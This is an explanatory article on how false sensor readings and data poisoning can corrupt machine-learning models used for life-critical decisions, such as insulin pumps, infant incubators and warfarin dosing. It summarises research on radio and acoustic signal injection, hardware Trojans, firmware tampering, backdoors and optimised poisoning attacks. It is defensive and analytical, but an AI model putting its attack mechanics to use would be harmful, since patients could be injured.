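# Data poisoning of edge sensors and connected devices in life-critical machine learning

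## How does a sensor reading become a life-critical decision?

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data a machine-learning model learns from. Because the model learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, anyone who controls some of the examples can influence what it does later. The first known attack, in 2006, misled a program that generated signatures for computer worms, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), the current taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

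The same problem arises where the examples come from physical instruments, such as a glucose sensor under the skin, a thermometer in an incubator or a radar unit on a car. These are edge devices, which are sensors, wearables, controllers and gateways that process data near where it is measured. Some of them supply data for life-critical decisions, which can directly cause death or serious injury if they are wrong. A false reading gives the wrong value for the quantity being measured, whether because of a fault or an attack.

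Insulin dosing is a convenient example because the whole chain from sensor to decision fits on one person's body. People with type 1 diabetes produce no insulin, the hormone that lets tissue absorb glucose. An automated insulin delivery system supplies it through a pump, and nobody can remove a dose once it has been delivered. Too much insulin can kill within hours and too little within days, according to *GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, 2024), which describes an experimental system of this kind.

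### From the skin to the pump

A continuous glucose monitor uses a filament to measure glucose in the interstitial fluid, the liquid between the cells. Glucose there follows blood glucose with a delay. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* (Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues, 2026) explains that this delay matters most after meals and during exercise, when glucose changes quickly. A reading can therefore differ from current blood glucose even when every component works as designed.

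In most monitors, an enzyme on the filament reacts with glucose and produces a very small electric current. The filament and its enzyme form the transducer, which turns a chemical or physical quantity into an electrical one. An amplifier converts the current into a usable voltage, and a digitiser turns the voltage into a number. Firmware, the software built into the device, smooths this number and converts it to a glucose concentration in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), using a calibration that relates current to concentration. The monitor typically produces one value every five minutes.

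A radio link, usually Bluetooth, carries the value onward. The dosing algorithm typically runs on a smartphone or on the pump itself, according to *The Pharmaceutical Industry’s Future*. In the Medtronic system examined in *Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security* (2026), the controller and pump are one device. Other systems combine parts from several makers. The FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, cleared the pump and dosing software of one product, the iLet, as two devices that work with a compatible glucose monitor. *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2024) describes a longer path, in which a phone app sends readings to a model on a cloud server and the server returns the dose to the app or the pump.

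In GlucOS, the dosing step runs each time a new reading arrives. The software collects recent readings and insulin doses, and a predictive model uses them to estimate where glucose is heading and how much insulin to give. The software then issues a command setting the delivery rate for the next 30 minutes, which a driver translates into low-level instructions for the pump. Commercial systems run on a similar schedule. *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes* (Galeano, Mobilia and colleagues, 2026) reports that they adjust delivery about every five minutes and that their forecasts mostly reach 30 to 60 minutes ahead.

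A little arithmetic shows what an error does on this path. Suppose that the true glucose is G, that the sensor reads G + e, and that the controller aims at a target T. A simple correction dose is the one that should lower glucose by the gap between reading and target, which is G + e − T. If the dose works exactly as expected, glucose ends at

G − (G + e − T) = T − e.

The starting value cancels out, and the person ends up below target by the size of the error, e. With a target of 110 mg/dL and a sensor that reads 50 too high, the result is 60 mg/dL, which is hypoglycaemia (below about 70). If the error persists, a controller that corrects every five minutes tends towards the same result, because it steers the incorrect reading to the target. An error that lasts for one reading does much less damage, since the controller can cut delivery when the next value arrives. Real controllers also cap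 their doses.

Cutting insulin delivery is a limited remedy for a mistaken dose, because the insulin already delivered keeps working long after the readings are right again. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues report that rapid-acting insulin starts working in 10 to 15 minutes and peaks at one to two hours, and Venugopalan and colleagues allow up to six hours for full absorption.

Automated systems still rely on people to announce meals and exercise, as Isaacs (2026) notes in *Diabetes Dialogue*, but makers are working to remove this requirement. Bellini (2026), also in *Diabetes Dialogue*, describes a first trial in 24 adults of MiniMed Vivera, an algorithm that may hold glucose targets without meal announcements. Fewer announcements mean less work for the patient, but they also leave the sensor as almost the only source of information about what the patient needs.

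### The stored copy

The reading that reaches the pump is also stored. In GlucOS, the core software logs events, and separate apps use the logs to train models. A reading affects a dose within minutes through the operational route, but through this second route it may not affect anything for weeks or months.

Developers first clean the data by aligning timestamps, filling gaps and dropping values that no living person could have. Each example then gets a label, which is the answer the model should learn to give. In many fields a specialist assigns the label, such as a cardiologist who marks a heartbeat as abnormal. Glucose forecasting needs no specialist, because the label is the same sensor's reading 30 or 60 minutes later.

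A false reading enters the training set twice, as an input and as the right answer to an earlier input. If the sensor reads 50 too high throughout, the data that developers hold back for testing contain the same error, and the model scores well on them. Developers need a second instrument, such as a finger-prick blood test, to detect the problem.

Finally, the developers retrain the model and send the new version to the devices. Regular retraining is useful because the data a model receives change over time, as patients age and change their habits and plant equipment wears. This change is called concept drift. Retraining doesn't have to happen at a central site. In on-device learning, the edge device updates the model from its own readings. In federated learning, many devices or sites send model updates, but no raw data, to a server that combines them.

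Provenance and attestation help developers judge stored data. Provenance is a record of where data came from and what was done to it. Attestation is cryptographic evidence that a device is the expected one and runs the expected software. Neither proves that a reading was true, because a genuine device with approved software can still have a bad sensor.

### Faults, evasion and poisoning

The research literature uses "poisoning" more narrowly than everyday usage, which often applies it to any bad sensor data. The distinction matters because different kinds of bad data need different remedies.

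A sensor fault is an unintended cause of false readings, such as drift, bias, a stuck value or a manufacturing defect. It can begin at any time, and its direct effect lasts until the sensor recovers or someone replaces it.

In evasion, an attacker manipulates the inputs of a trained model to change its output. The attacker acts at the moment of the decision, perhaps by altering a value on the radio link or by signal injection, which uses sound, light or electromagnetic fields to change a sensor's output without changing the quantity it measures. The model's output returns to normal when the manipulation stops, though any physical harm remains.

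Data poisoning happens earlier than evasion, while training data are being collected. Its effect appears only after training and can outlast both the attacker's access and the sensor. A hospital can stop evasion by replacing the compromised monitor, but if the monitor's old readings were used to train a model, someone must also find those readings and retrain the model without them.

The categories describe causes, and one stretch of bad data can fall under more than one of them. An attacker who falsifies a glucose signal for a week commits evasion during that week. If the log is later used for training, the same readings also count as poisoning, provided the attacker intended them to corrupt the next model. A biased sensor can damage that model in much the same way without an attacker. NIST's taxonomy (Vassilev et al.) excludes such non-adversarial failures, which is reasonable for a security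 document but omits a source of error that a patient would experience the same way.

The term "evasion" also applies only to attacks on a trained model. A false reading that misleads a fixed formula is an attack on the system, but it isn't adversarial machine learning in the strict sense. The distinction is less clear for insulin controllers. Venugopalan and colleagues count linear regression and model predictive control as traditional machine learning, and Galeano and colleagues list personalised "self-learning" algorithms among the features of commercial systems. A controller that adjusts even a few settings from a patient's past readings has a small training route.

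### What the attacker wants from the model

NIST sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, the stage of the attack, and what the attacker controls and knows. For poisoning, the goal matters most in practice.

Availability poisoning degrades a model's performance on all inputs, so a poisoned glucose forecaster would be less accurate for every patient at all hours. The simplest method is label flipping, in which the attacker supplies training examples with wrong answers. It may need a high poisoning rate, which is the share of the training data that the attacker controls. Vassilev and colleagues observe that developers can usually detect availability poisoning through ordinary performance measures, because accuracy falls sharply.

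Targeted poisoning changes the model's output on a small number of chosen cases and leaves the rest alone, so average accuracy reveals very little about it. A variant, subpopulation poisoning, affects everyone who shares certain features, such as patients above a given age in a dosing model. Vassilev and colleagues call targeted attacks notoriously hard to defend against and cite an impossibility result for defenses against subpopulation poisoning.

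A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a model during training and that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern. Without the pattern, the model performs normally, including in tests. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later inputs. A compromised sensor can provide both because its readings are used in both operation and training, whereas an attack on a website's image classifier might take separate break-ins.

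The taxonomy also distinguishes clean-label attacks, in which the attacker can alter the examples but not their labels. Vassilev and colleagues consider this assumption more realistic in many settings. It fits a hospital where doctors label the scans, but not glucose forecasting, where whoever controls the sensor also controls the labels.

Model poisoning is a separate category in which the attacker changes the model directly, for instance through malicious updates in federated learning or malicious code from a supplier.

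Some attacks fit more than one category. Industrial plant operators often retrain their attack detectors on operating data to keep up with drift in the plant. During retraining, an attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors so that the detector learns to treat them as normal and misses a real attack later. Vassilev and colleagues classify this as availability poisoning, though missing one kind of attack looks at least as much like a targeted failure.

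Elnawawy and colleagues examined 20 medical devices with machine learning from the FDA's list and matched each one's algorithm to published attacks. Most of the algorithms were open to attacks during use, and a few to attacks during training. They argue that attacks during use are also easier because they need fewer false inputs. The devices open to training attacks were mostly in hospitals and diagnostic centres, where one set of sensors collects data from many patients. The researchers did not attack the devices, so the results show exposure only in principle. Where makers had not published the algorithm, the researchers inferred it from the device's task.

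### Do neural networks dose insulin yet?

In 2024 Venugopalan and colleagues wrote that no automated insulin delivery system used deep neural networks, which are models made of many layers of simple adjustable units. The reason they gave was that nobody can easily inspect how such a network reaches its answer, and a wrong answer could be lethal.

For products on sale, the statement still appears to hold. Galeano and colleagues sort the commercial control algorithms into three classes:

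- Model predictive control forecasts glucose from a mathematical model and picks the dose with the best forecast. Control-IQ, Omnipod 5, CamAPS FX and DBLG1 use it.
- Proportional-integral-derivative control responds to the present error, the accumulated past error and the rate of change. MiniMed 780G uses it.
- Fuzzy logic applies graded if-then rules. The MD-Logic system uses it.

None of these is a deep network. However, the list is indirect evidence, and some makers keep their methods private. Elnawawy and colleagues could not determine which technique is used in Advisor Pro, an FDA-cleared dosing app from DreaMed. Pennic (2026) reports in *FDA Clears DreaMed MODI* that DreaMed has since obtained clearance for MODI, an app that autonomously adjusts injected insulin doses for people with type 2 diabetes. Marketing language does not establish which technique a product uses either. Diabeloop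 (2026) describes itself as a pioneer in "therapeutic artificial intelligence", but the list above places its DBLG1 under model predictive control.

The statement was already too strong for research systems when it appeared. Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues had tested a neural network that detected unannounced meals and delivered a recommended dose, in *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation* (2023). It detected 83.3% of meals, taking 26 minutes on average, and about one in six of its detections was false. GlucOS itself contains a deep network, and a simpler controller limits the network's doses.

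Later trials used a network for the whole dosing step. UVA Health's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* reports that, in 15 adults over 20 hours, the network kept glucose in range 86% of the time, compared with 87% for an advanced conventional algorithm, and used a sixth of the computation. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a systematic review, reports a further pilot in which six adults used a network for a week of ordinary life. That network needed 11 kilobytes of storage, compared with about 3,500 for the earlier version, and 99% of its small doses were within 0.032 units of the original algorithm's. *Application of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Event-Triggered Control for Networked Artificial Pancreas* (2026) describes a proposal to run a network that learns by trial and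 error on AndroidAPS, a do-it-yourself system.

These trials are small and short, and in the six-person pilot the network closely reproduced an existing controller's doses. For now, the network is attractive because it fits on a cheap chip. But the Virginia team also hopes such networks will learn from the data of the wearer and thousands of other users. If that happens, stored readings will influence doses far more directly than they do in today's commercial pumps.

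### Other life-critical uses

Insulin dosing is in the middle of the range, both in how long people have to correct an error and in how much of the decision a learned model makes.

| Use | Typical sensor | Decision | Time to correct an error | Learned models today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient monitoring | Heart, breathing and nerve-signal sensors | Whether to alert staff or change treatment | Seconds in surgery, minutes to hours on a ward | Advise a person |
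| Driving | Camera, radar, lidar (laser ranging) | Whether to brake or steer | Seconds or less | Decide, in driver assistance and driverless taxis |
| Water treatment | Chlorine, acidity, cloudiness and flow sensors | How much chemical to add; whether to stop supply | Minutes to hours, depending on storage | Mostly research, some advice to operators |
| Gas detection | Chemical or infrared gas sensor | Whether to sound an alarm, ventilate or shut down | Seconds to minutes | Mostly research; fixed thresholds usually decide |

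The times are order-of-magnitude estimates, and individual plants and products differ. Limiting a system to advising people also protects less than it may seem to. Elnawawy and colleagues give the example of a system that monitors a patient's nerves during spinal surgery. The surgeon makes the decision, but a wrong output could still be fatal because there may be no time to check it. They add that clinicians may struggle to recognise a wrong output, because healthy values vary so much between patients and an emergency team often has no earlier readings for comparison.

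## Where can false readings enter?

A false reading can enter anywhere between the quantity a sensor measures and the data a model learns from. The entry points differ in what an attacker must access and how many devices the change affects. A change near the sensor affects the live decision and, if the system stores the reading, the training data. A change to the stored copy affects only models trained on it later. Faults and mistakes can introduce false readings at the same points.

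### The surroundings of the sensor

The simplest method is to change the sensor's surroundings without touching the device. If someone holds a warm object against a room thermometer, it correctly measures the temperature at its probe, but the reading is too high for the room. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Giechaskiel and Rasmussen, 2020) does not count this as signal injection, because the heat actually changes what the sensor measures. A better circuit would not help, but a second thermometer elsewhere in the room might.

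The attacker has to get close to the sensors and usually affects only one or a few. The false readings change the live decision immediately. An attacker can also poison a model this way, but it is laborious because they must keep producing false values until the log contains enough of them to affect training.

False readings can enter without an attacker. If a skin probe comes loose inside an incubator, it measures the temperature of the air instead of the baby's skin. When the air is cooler than the skin, the incubator heats a baby who was already warm enough, even though the probe would still pass every electronic test.

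### How signal injection works

Signal injection by radio begins in the wiring. Many sensors produce only a very small voltage, and the wires that carry it to the amplifier pick up radio waves as an antenna does. This interference can cause false readings, even though a filter that removes fast changes should take it out. The interference swings up and down millions of times a second and averages to zero, whereas a temperature changes over minutes.

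Amplifiers are not perfectly linear, so they can turn oscillating interference into a steady offset, an effect engineers call rectification. If an input x produces an output of x + 0.2x², for example, a swing of +1 gives 1.2 and a swing of −1 gives −0.8, so the output averages 0.2 although the input averages zero. A filter after a temperature sensor's amplifier lets this offset through, because a slowly changing temperature also produces a nearly steady voltage.

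For one common type of transistor, Tu, Rampazzi and colleagues, in *Trick or Heat?* (2019), give the change in current as

ΔI = (V / V_T)² × I / 4.

V is the amplitude of the interference at the amplifier's input, I is the transistor's normal current, and V_T is a constant of about 26 millivolts at room temperature. Interference of 10 millivolts therefore shifts the current by almost 4%. Because V is squared, the offset is proportional to the power of the interference and, in open air, falls with the square of the distance from the transmitter. An attacker can set the size of the error by changing the signal's strength, and Tu and colleagues found that different frequencies pushed the reading up or down.

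Accelerometers have a mechanical weakness. A chip accelerometer contains a tiny mass on springs and works out acceleration from how far the mass moves. Like any mass on springs, it has a resonant frequency, at which a small push produces a large swing. Sound at that frequency shakes the mass while the device lies still on a table. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, which systematises research on sensor vulnerabilities, describe how the sensor's own electronics can turn this vibration into a believable reading:

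- In saturation, the swing is too large for the amplifier. If the amplifier cuts off more of the top than of the bottom, the average shifts and the sensor reports a constant acceleration.
- In aliasing, the converter samples the signal too slowly to follow it. A converter that takes 100 samples a second from a vibration of 1,001 cycles a second catches each sample slightly later in the cycle, and the record shows one slow movement per second. At exactly 1,000 cycles, every sample falls at the same point and the record shows a constant acceleration.

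In each case the software receives a number in the right format, often within the normal range, from the right device. Encrypting or signing the number protects it only against later tampering. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen point out that there is no way to authenticate the measurement itself, or the analogue connection between a sensor and its microcontroller. Putting the whole sensor on one chip with a digital output does not solve the problem, since acoustic attacks have worked on accelerometers and gyroscopes of that kind.

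### The infant incubator

Tu and colleagues tested what such an offset does to a complete medical control system by aiming radio interference at a commercial infant incubator, the Air-Shields Isolette C100, without touching its hardware or software. Newborn babies regulate their temperature poorly, so the incubator measures the skin with a thermistor (a resistor whose resistance changes with temperature) and adjusts the cabin temperature to hold the skin at a preset value.

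When the researchers made the skin reading too low, the incubator turned up the heat. From 1.9 metres away, they brought the cabin to 38.5 °C in less than ten minutes. When they made the reading too high, the cabin cooled. From 1 metre away, they brought it down from 36 °C to 29 °C, close to room temperature, and it took about half an hour to drop below 32 °C. No temperature alarm went off. From the next room, through a 15-centimetre wall, they could still lower the skin reading by 4.5 °C or raise it by 3.4 °C.

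One alarm failed because it compares the skin reading with the preset value, and the interference had changed the skin reading. Another failed because it goes off only when the cabin air exceeds 38.5 °C, and the heating stopped at that limit. The incubator had no alarm for a cold cabin. The remaining safeguard is that nurses take the baby's temperature by hand, usually every four hours, or every 30 to 60 minutes if the baby is unstable.

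The researchers measured dangerous conditions in the cabin air but inferred the injury to a patient from medical literature. They tested only one model of incubator. They also assumed that the attacker could see the display or the indicator lights while adjusting the signal.

They then tried nine other devices, including laboratory ovens, a 3D printer and consumer temperature controllers. The greatest distance at which they could shift a reading by half a degree ranged from 25 centimetres for the printer to an estimated 16 metres for one of the controllers. The type of sensor was a poor predictor of a device's vulnerability. Radio waves produced no stable change in a platinum resistance thermometer on a test board, yet the controller with the longest estimated attack distance also used a resistance thermometer. Wiring, shielding and the choice of amplifier seem to matter more.

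Two of the ten devices were logging thermometers, the kind staff use to check whether vaccines have stayed cold. From half a metre away, the researchers raised one thermometer's reading from 26 °C to 49 °C or lowered it to 20 °C. A false record could lead staff to throw away good vaccine or use spoiled vaccine. If a developer later trains a model on that log, the injected signal also poisons the training data.

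### The reach of signal injection

Xiao and colleagues compared published attacks by range, cost, size and the knowledge they require. Their figures are the best any research group has demonstrated, so most attempts would fall short of them.

| Signal | Sensors affected | Longest range shown | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound | Microphones | About 20 m | Long range needs larger equipment |
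| Sound or ultrasound | Accelerometers, gyroscopes | 7.7 m | Attacker must know the resonant frequency of the target sensor |
| Laser | Microphones | 25 m | Beam must stay on the target |
| Radio waves | Many types, through their wiring | Over 10 m, but often 10 cm or less | Costly, bulky equipment; attacker must know the sensitive frequencies |
| Power and ground wiring | Many types | Over 10 m | Attacker must reach the wiring |

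Xiao and colleagues put the incubator set-up in their most expensive category, above $10,000, and classed it as a fixed installation. Tu and colleagues suggested that an attacker could build a hand-held version, but their results came from laboratory equipment.

A false reading doesn't always lead to a wrong decision. Flight controllers, for example, are insensitive to most fast oscillations in their gyroscope readings. A steady error is more dangerous because a feedback controller corrects for a problem that doesn't exist, as the incubator did. A steady error is even worse when the system adds up readings over time. A gyroscope measures the rate of turning, so a constant error of 1 degree per second puts the calculated heading 60 degrees off after a minute.

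Walls and metal cases offer less protection when the signal arrives through a cable. *PowerRadio* (Jiang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) used the ground wire, the safety conductor that connects the sockets of a building. A signal on this wire leaks onto the sensor's adjacent measurement wire. The interference would cancel out if the two sides of the circuit matched perfectly, but real components never match exactly, so the remainder shows up as a measurement. Circuit breakers don't stop the attack because they react to excessive current, while the attack relies on voltage.

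All 17 sensors that the researchers tested gave false outputs. An accelerometer at rest reported twice the acceleration of gravity, and a pedal sensor at 2 degrees reported 40. In those tests, however, the researchers fed the signal straight into the ground connection of the board that drove the sensor. The tests from other sockets and rooms, at up to 15 metres, used cameras and microphones, so the 15-metre range is weak evidence about pedal sensors and weaker evidence about medical ones. The researchers also used a replica of household wiring, to avoid injecting interference into a live grid. Even so, shared wiring is a problem for anyone who relies on spare sensors, because interference of this kind can reach all of them at once, as Xiao and colleagues note.

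Magnetic fields can be much cheaper to use. Mohammad Al Faruque of the University of California told pv magazine in 2026 that his team had hidden a remotely controlled magnetic device in a coffee mug, using parts that cost about $45. Placed near a solar inverter, which converts the output of solar panels for the grid, such a device can alter the readings of the current and voltage sensors that control the inverter. Al Faruque knew of no reported real cases, though he thought that most would go unreported. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen wrote in 2020 that signal injection had so far been carried out openly only in laboratories. There is good evidence that these attacks work, but no public evidence here that anyone has used them to cause harm. The lack of cases is only weak reassurance, because an attack that leaves a normal-looking number in a log would be hard to find afterwards.

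### Hardware altered in the supply chain

Signal injection depends on a weakness that the sensor happens to have, but someone in the supply chain can also add one on purpose. In *SenTrojan*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built hardware Trojans for sensors. These Trojans are hidden circuit changes that stay inactive until a light, sound or radio signal from outside triggers them, so the attacker needs no network access. A dishonest designer, factory, assembler or maintenance worker could make the change.

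Some of the Trojans add a small circuit that monitors the sensor's signal, and others only alter existing parts. In one temperature sensor, the only change was longer wiring, which raised the largest error that interference could cause from 5.6 °C to 27.1 °C. Across 14 sensors, the triggers worked in 82% to 100% of attempts. In a driving simulation connected to a real brake-pressure sensor, the triggered sensor reported zero pressure and the simulated car hit an obstacle.

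Ordinary inspection is unlikely to find such a change. An acceptance test checks how a thermometer responds to temperature, and few testers would also check how it responds to a laser. While inactive, the altered sensors matched unaltered ones to more than 97%, and the difference was within the measurement error that makers of comparable sensors allow. An inspector who noticed an odd component could easily mistake it for a manufacturing defect or a cheap substitute.

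Some of these Trojans keep the output false after the trigger has stopped, until someone resets or replaces the sensor. They suit poisoning better than ordinary signal injection does, because one short visit by the attacker could corrupt weeks of stored readings. They resemble backdoors, but the attacker plants them in a circuit rather than a model. The two could also work together. Xiao and colleagues cite experiments in which the distortion from a sensor attack triggered a backdoor in a neural network.

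Wang and colleagues demonstrated prototypes, mostly on separate circuit boards, and did not find an implant in a product on sale. Their attack also needs an insider first, then someone or something near each device to send the trigger. A defective batch of components reaches just as many devices without an insider or a nearby trigger.

### Firmware, credentials and updates

An attacker who can change how a glucose monitor's firmware calculates readings can falsify them without an antenna. If the altered firmware multiplies every value by 1.2, a true glucose of 250 mg/dL reads as 300. A single correction dose aimed at 110 would then lower glucose by 190, leaving the person hypoglycaemic at 60. An automated controller would do better because the error shrinks as glucose falls. It would settle at a reading of 110, when the true value is about 92. The same firmware change could therefore injure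 someone who injects insulin but barely affect someone whose pump adjusts doses automatically.

The number of devices at risk depends on which credential the attacker gets. A password unique to one device gives access only to that device, while a password that the maker reused gives access to every device that has it. With the signing key, which proves that an update comes from the maker, an attacker can compromise every device that installs a malicious update. Attestation can reveal unapproved firmware, but an update signed with the stolen key would look like the approved version.

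Firmware affects the readings a model uses in both training and operation. If every monitor in a fleet reads 20% high, a forecasting model trained on those readings will still look accurate, as it does with a single biased sensor. A mistaken factory calibration or a faulty update causes the same error without an attacker.

Wrong units are a related mistake. Some countries report glucose in millimoles per litre, and one millimole per litre is about 18 mg/dL. A program that reads 6 mmol/L as 6 mg/dL is wrong by a factor of 18. A simple range check will catch that error but miss smaller mismatches. For example, glucose is about 11% higher in plasma than in whole blood, so two datasets that use different references can disagree by that much while every value in them looks plausible.

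### Radio links and gateways

To alter a reading on its way to the controller, an attacker has to be within radio range and find a link that doesn't properly check who sent the message. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen cite earlier work in which radio messages faked tyre pressures, altered the flow of insulin and changed pacemaker settings to deliver shock commands. They leave such attacks out of their survey because cryptography can easily protect a digital link. That is true of new designs but doesn't help a patient whose implant lacks the protection.

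A gateway collects readings from several sensors and passes them on, so an attacker who takes over one gateway may control every reading from a ward or a section of a plant. Encryption between sensor and gateway doesn't prevent this if the gateway decrypts the readings to convert them to another format. If each sensor signs its readings and the final recipient checks the signatures, a compromised gateway can still delay or drop readings but can't rewrite them unnoticed.

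Dropped readings also do damage, because software often fills the gap. Suppose a glucose monitor reads 100 mg/dL, loses its connection for an hour, and then reads 110. During that hour, the patient's glucose fell to 55 and the patient ate something. Linear interpolation fills the gap with values between 100 and 110. The insulin pump has missed a dangerous low, and the training data now show stable glucose instead of an example that would have been especially useful for training. An attacker could cause the same errors by blocking the radio signal at the right time, without forging any reading.

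Clock errors mainly affect training. If a pump's clock is 30 minutes fast, a dose given at noon is logged at 12:30. If the insulin's effect peaks at 13:30, it appears to have taken 60 minutes instead of 90, and a model trained on the merged records learns that insulin works faster than it does.

A device assigned to the wrong patient is harder to notice than any of these because its readings are accurate, its signatures are valid, and the provenance record repeats the wrong name. The live system may treat one person based on another's glucose readings, and the training set combines data from two people as if they were one.

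### Stored data, labels and outside datasets

An attacker who targets the stored training data needs write access to a cloud store, the account of someone who labels the data, or a way to contribute to a dataset that other people download. Contributing to a shared dataset may not require a break-in. Once the developers retrain on the poisoned data, it can affect every device that installs the new model.

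An attacker can change the labels without altering the signals. If someone marks abnormal heartbeats as normal, the recordings are still genuine, so any check on the sensors will pass. A tired specialist can mislabel recordings in the same way, though the pattern of errors is usually less useful to an attacker.

If an attacker alters readings after they are stored, correct copies may survive on the devices or in a backup, and comparing them with the stored data will show what changed. If the readings were already false when they arrived, there is no correct original to restore. The problem is worse with outside datasets, because a developer who downloads one usually cannot measure the patients again with a second instrument.

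### Do physical attacks matter less because they do not scale?

Physical attacks on sensors generally pose less risk than direct tampering with the dataset when the target is a model trained on many people's data. An attacker with an antenna can reach one incubator, whereas a poisoned dataset can affect thousands of patients. Poisoning usually needs many false readings, and collecting them one sensor at a time is slow. A glucose monitor that reports every five minutes produces 2,016 readings a week. One falsified week makes up 1.9% of a patient's readings for a year, but only 0.0019% of a year's readings from 1,000 such patients.

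The same figures show that a model personalised to one patient is far more exposed. An attacker who wants to hurt a particular person also doesn't need to attack at scale or tamper with training. One false reading can be enough if it triggers an irreversible action, such as injecting a large dose. If the controller keeps correcting itself, the attacker has to sustain the error, but this may not take long. The incubator reached 38.5 °C within ten minutes.

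Some physical attacks can affect many sensors at once. An attack through ground wiring can reach every sensor connected to it, and a Trojan can be built into a whole production run, although someone must still trigger it. If a technician calibrates every thermometer on a ward against one faulty reference, all of them will be wrong. The number of people who depend on a sensor can matter more than the number of sensors affected. For example, the reading from a single chlorine sensor at a water-treatment plant may affect a whole town.

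The table compares the entry points and lists the traces an investigator could hope to find at each, but products differ widely in what they log.

| Entry point | Access needed | Scale | What it changes | Trace left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | Closeness to the sensor | One sensor or one room | Operation; training if stored | Little in the device; perhaps a witness or a second sensor |
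| Signal injection | Centimetres to tens of metres, or shared wiring | One sensor, sometimes several nearby | Operation; training if stored | Normal-looking values |
| Altered hardware | A supplier or maintenance worker, then a nearby trigger | Up to a production run | Operation; training if stored | A physical change that is hard to recognise |
| Firmware and updates | A device password or the maker's signing key | One device to a whole fleet | Both | Changed code and update records |
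| Radio link | Radio range and a weak link | Usually one device | Both | A mismatch with the sensor's own log, if it keeps one |
| Gateway | Control of the gateway | A ward or section of a plant | Both | A mismatch with sensor logs; failed signatures, if sensors sign |
| Stored data and labels | Write access or a labeller's account | Every user of the next model | Training | Access logs and differences from backups |
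| Outside dataset | Ability to contribute data | Every model trained on it | Training | Often only the contributor's name |

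## How much can a small share of poisoned training data change a model?

The damage depends on the share of training records that are false, where those records fall in the data, and how many accurate records contradict them. If 2% of the records are false, the model's predictions may be a third too low for every patient, or correct for every patient except those whose readings contain a pattern that the attacker chose.

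### Poisoning as a two-level problem

Training a model means finding the settings that give the smallest error on the training data, and an attacker can plan around this. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, describe poisoning as two optimisation problems, one inside the other:

choose P to maximise E(H, θ*), where θ* is the θ that minimises L(T ∪ P, θ).

T is the honest training data, P the poisoned records, θ the model's settings and L the training error. E is the error on H, a set of honest cases. The inner problem is ordinary training, in which the learner minimises error on all the data it receives, both honest and poisoned. In the outer problem, the attacker looks for the poisoned records that make the trained model's error on H as large as possible. To harm particular patients, the attacker would measure E on those patients only.

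The attacker starts with some false records, trains a copy of the model, and moves each record a little in whichever direction raises E. They retrain and repeat until E stops rising. For linear regression, a formula gives the direction at each step. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger, 2020) reports that the same calculation is impractical for deep neural networks because the computation required grows with the cube of the number of settings. Attackers of large models therefore need approximations or simple rules.

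### Two false records in a hundred

Suppose a dosing model has a single setting, w, and predicts the dose y = wx from one input x. The training data contain 98 honest records with x = 1 and y = 1, so the right value of w is 1. An attacker adds two records with x = 5 and y = 0. Least squares picks the w that minimises the sum of the squared errors, which is

w = Σxy / Σx² = 98 / (98 + 2 × 25) = 98 / 148 = 0.66.

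Every dose is now a third too low. If the attacker had placed the same two records at x = 1, w would be 98/100 = 0.98, and the doses would be only 2% too low.

The difference comes from leverage, the pull a record has on the fitted line because of its position. In this model, leverage grows with the square of x. The two false records are 2% of the data, but they supply 50 of the 148 units in the denominator, or 34%. The attacker can also push w the other way. An honest record at x = 5 would have y = 5. If the two false records have y = 10 instead, then w = 198/148 = 1.34, and every dose is a third too high.

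A range check limits the damage even if it never detects the attack. If the software caps x at 2, the two records with y = 0 give w = 98/106 = 0.92, so doses are 8% too low instead of 34%. But if some real patients have x = 5, the software will wrongly treat their readings as 2.

Jagielski and colleagues saw the same pattern in data with many inputs. Their optimisation moved the false records away from the honest trend, and the most effective records lay near the corners of the permitted range, so they built a quicker attack that places records in the corners. It took about a tenth of a second on data where the full optimisation took more than five minutes, but it usually did somewhat less damage.

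### Warfarin doses

Both research groups tested their attacks on models that predict the right dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, from a patient's demographic details, genes and other medicines. The right dose differs widely between patients. Too much warfarin causes bleeding, and too little allows clots to form.

Jagielski and colleagues drew 1,400 records from a set of about 5,700 patients. In their main attack, the attacker knew the training data, the learning algorithm and the trained settings. At a poisoning rate of 20%, the attack on LASSO, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights, changed the predicted dose by at least 93% for three quarters of patients, at least 139% for half, and at least 359% for a tenth. At a poisoning rate of 8%, the predicted dose changed by about 75% for half of patients. The researchers describe the 93% as an average in their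 introduction, but their results table gives it as the 25th percentile.

A dose can't fall by more than 100%, so unless the model predicted negative doses, half of the patients would have received more than twice the right amount. A developer who tested such a model on unpoisoned records would almost certainly notice the error. Poisoning 20% of the training data would also be hard for an attacker, and Jagielski and colleagues note that researchers have rarely considered higher rates.

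Keeping the training data secret gave little protection, though results varied by dataset. The attacker still knew the inputs and the algorithm, and could plan the attack on a similar dataset. On the warfarin data, this led to a squared error 9% higher for LASSO than when the attacker had the real training data, and 30% higher for ridge regression, which uses a different penalty. On house prices, the same approach against ridge regression produced less than half the error of an attack planned on the real data.

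Müller and colleagues tested a much weaker attacker, who did not know what kind of model the developers would train, could not see the training data, and contributed only 2% of the records. That share is realistic for this dataset, because its 59 contributors each supplied 1.7% of the records on average. The attacker took records with very high or very low doses from a similar dataset and switched each dose to the opposite extreme, keeping it within the permitted range and leaving the other values unchanged.

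The median error across seven models rose from 8.49 to 11.07, presumably in milligrams per week. The number of patients with an acceptable dose (within 20% of the right dose) fell by 21%.

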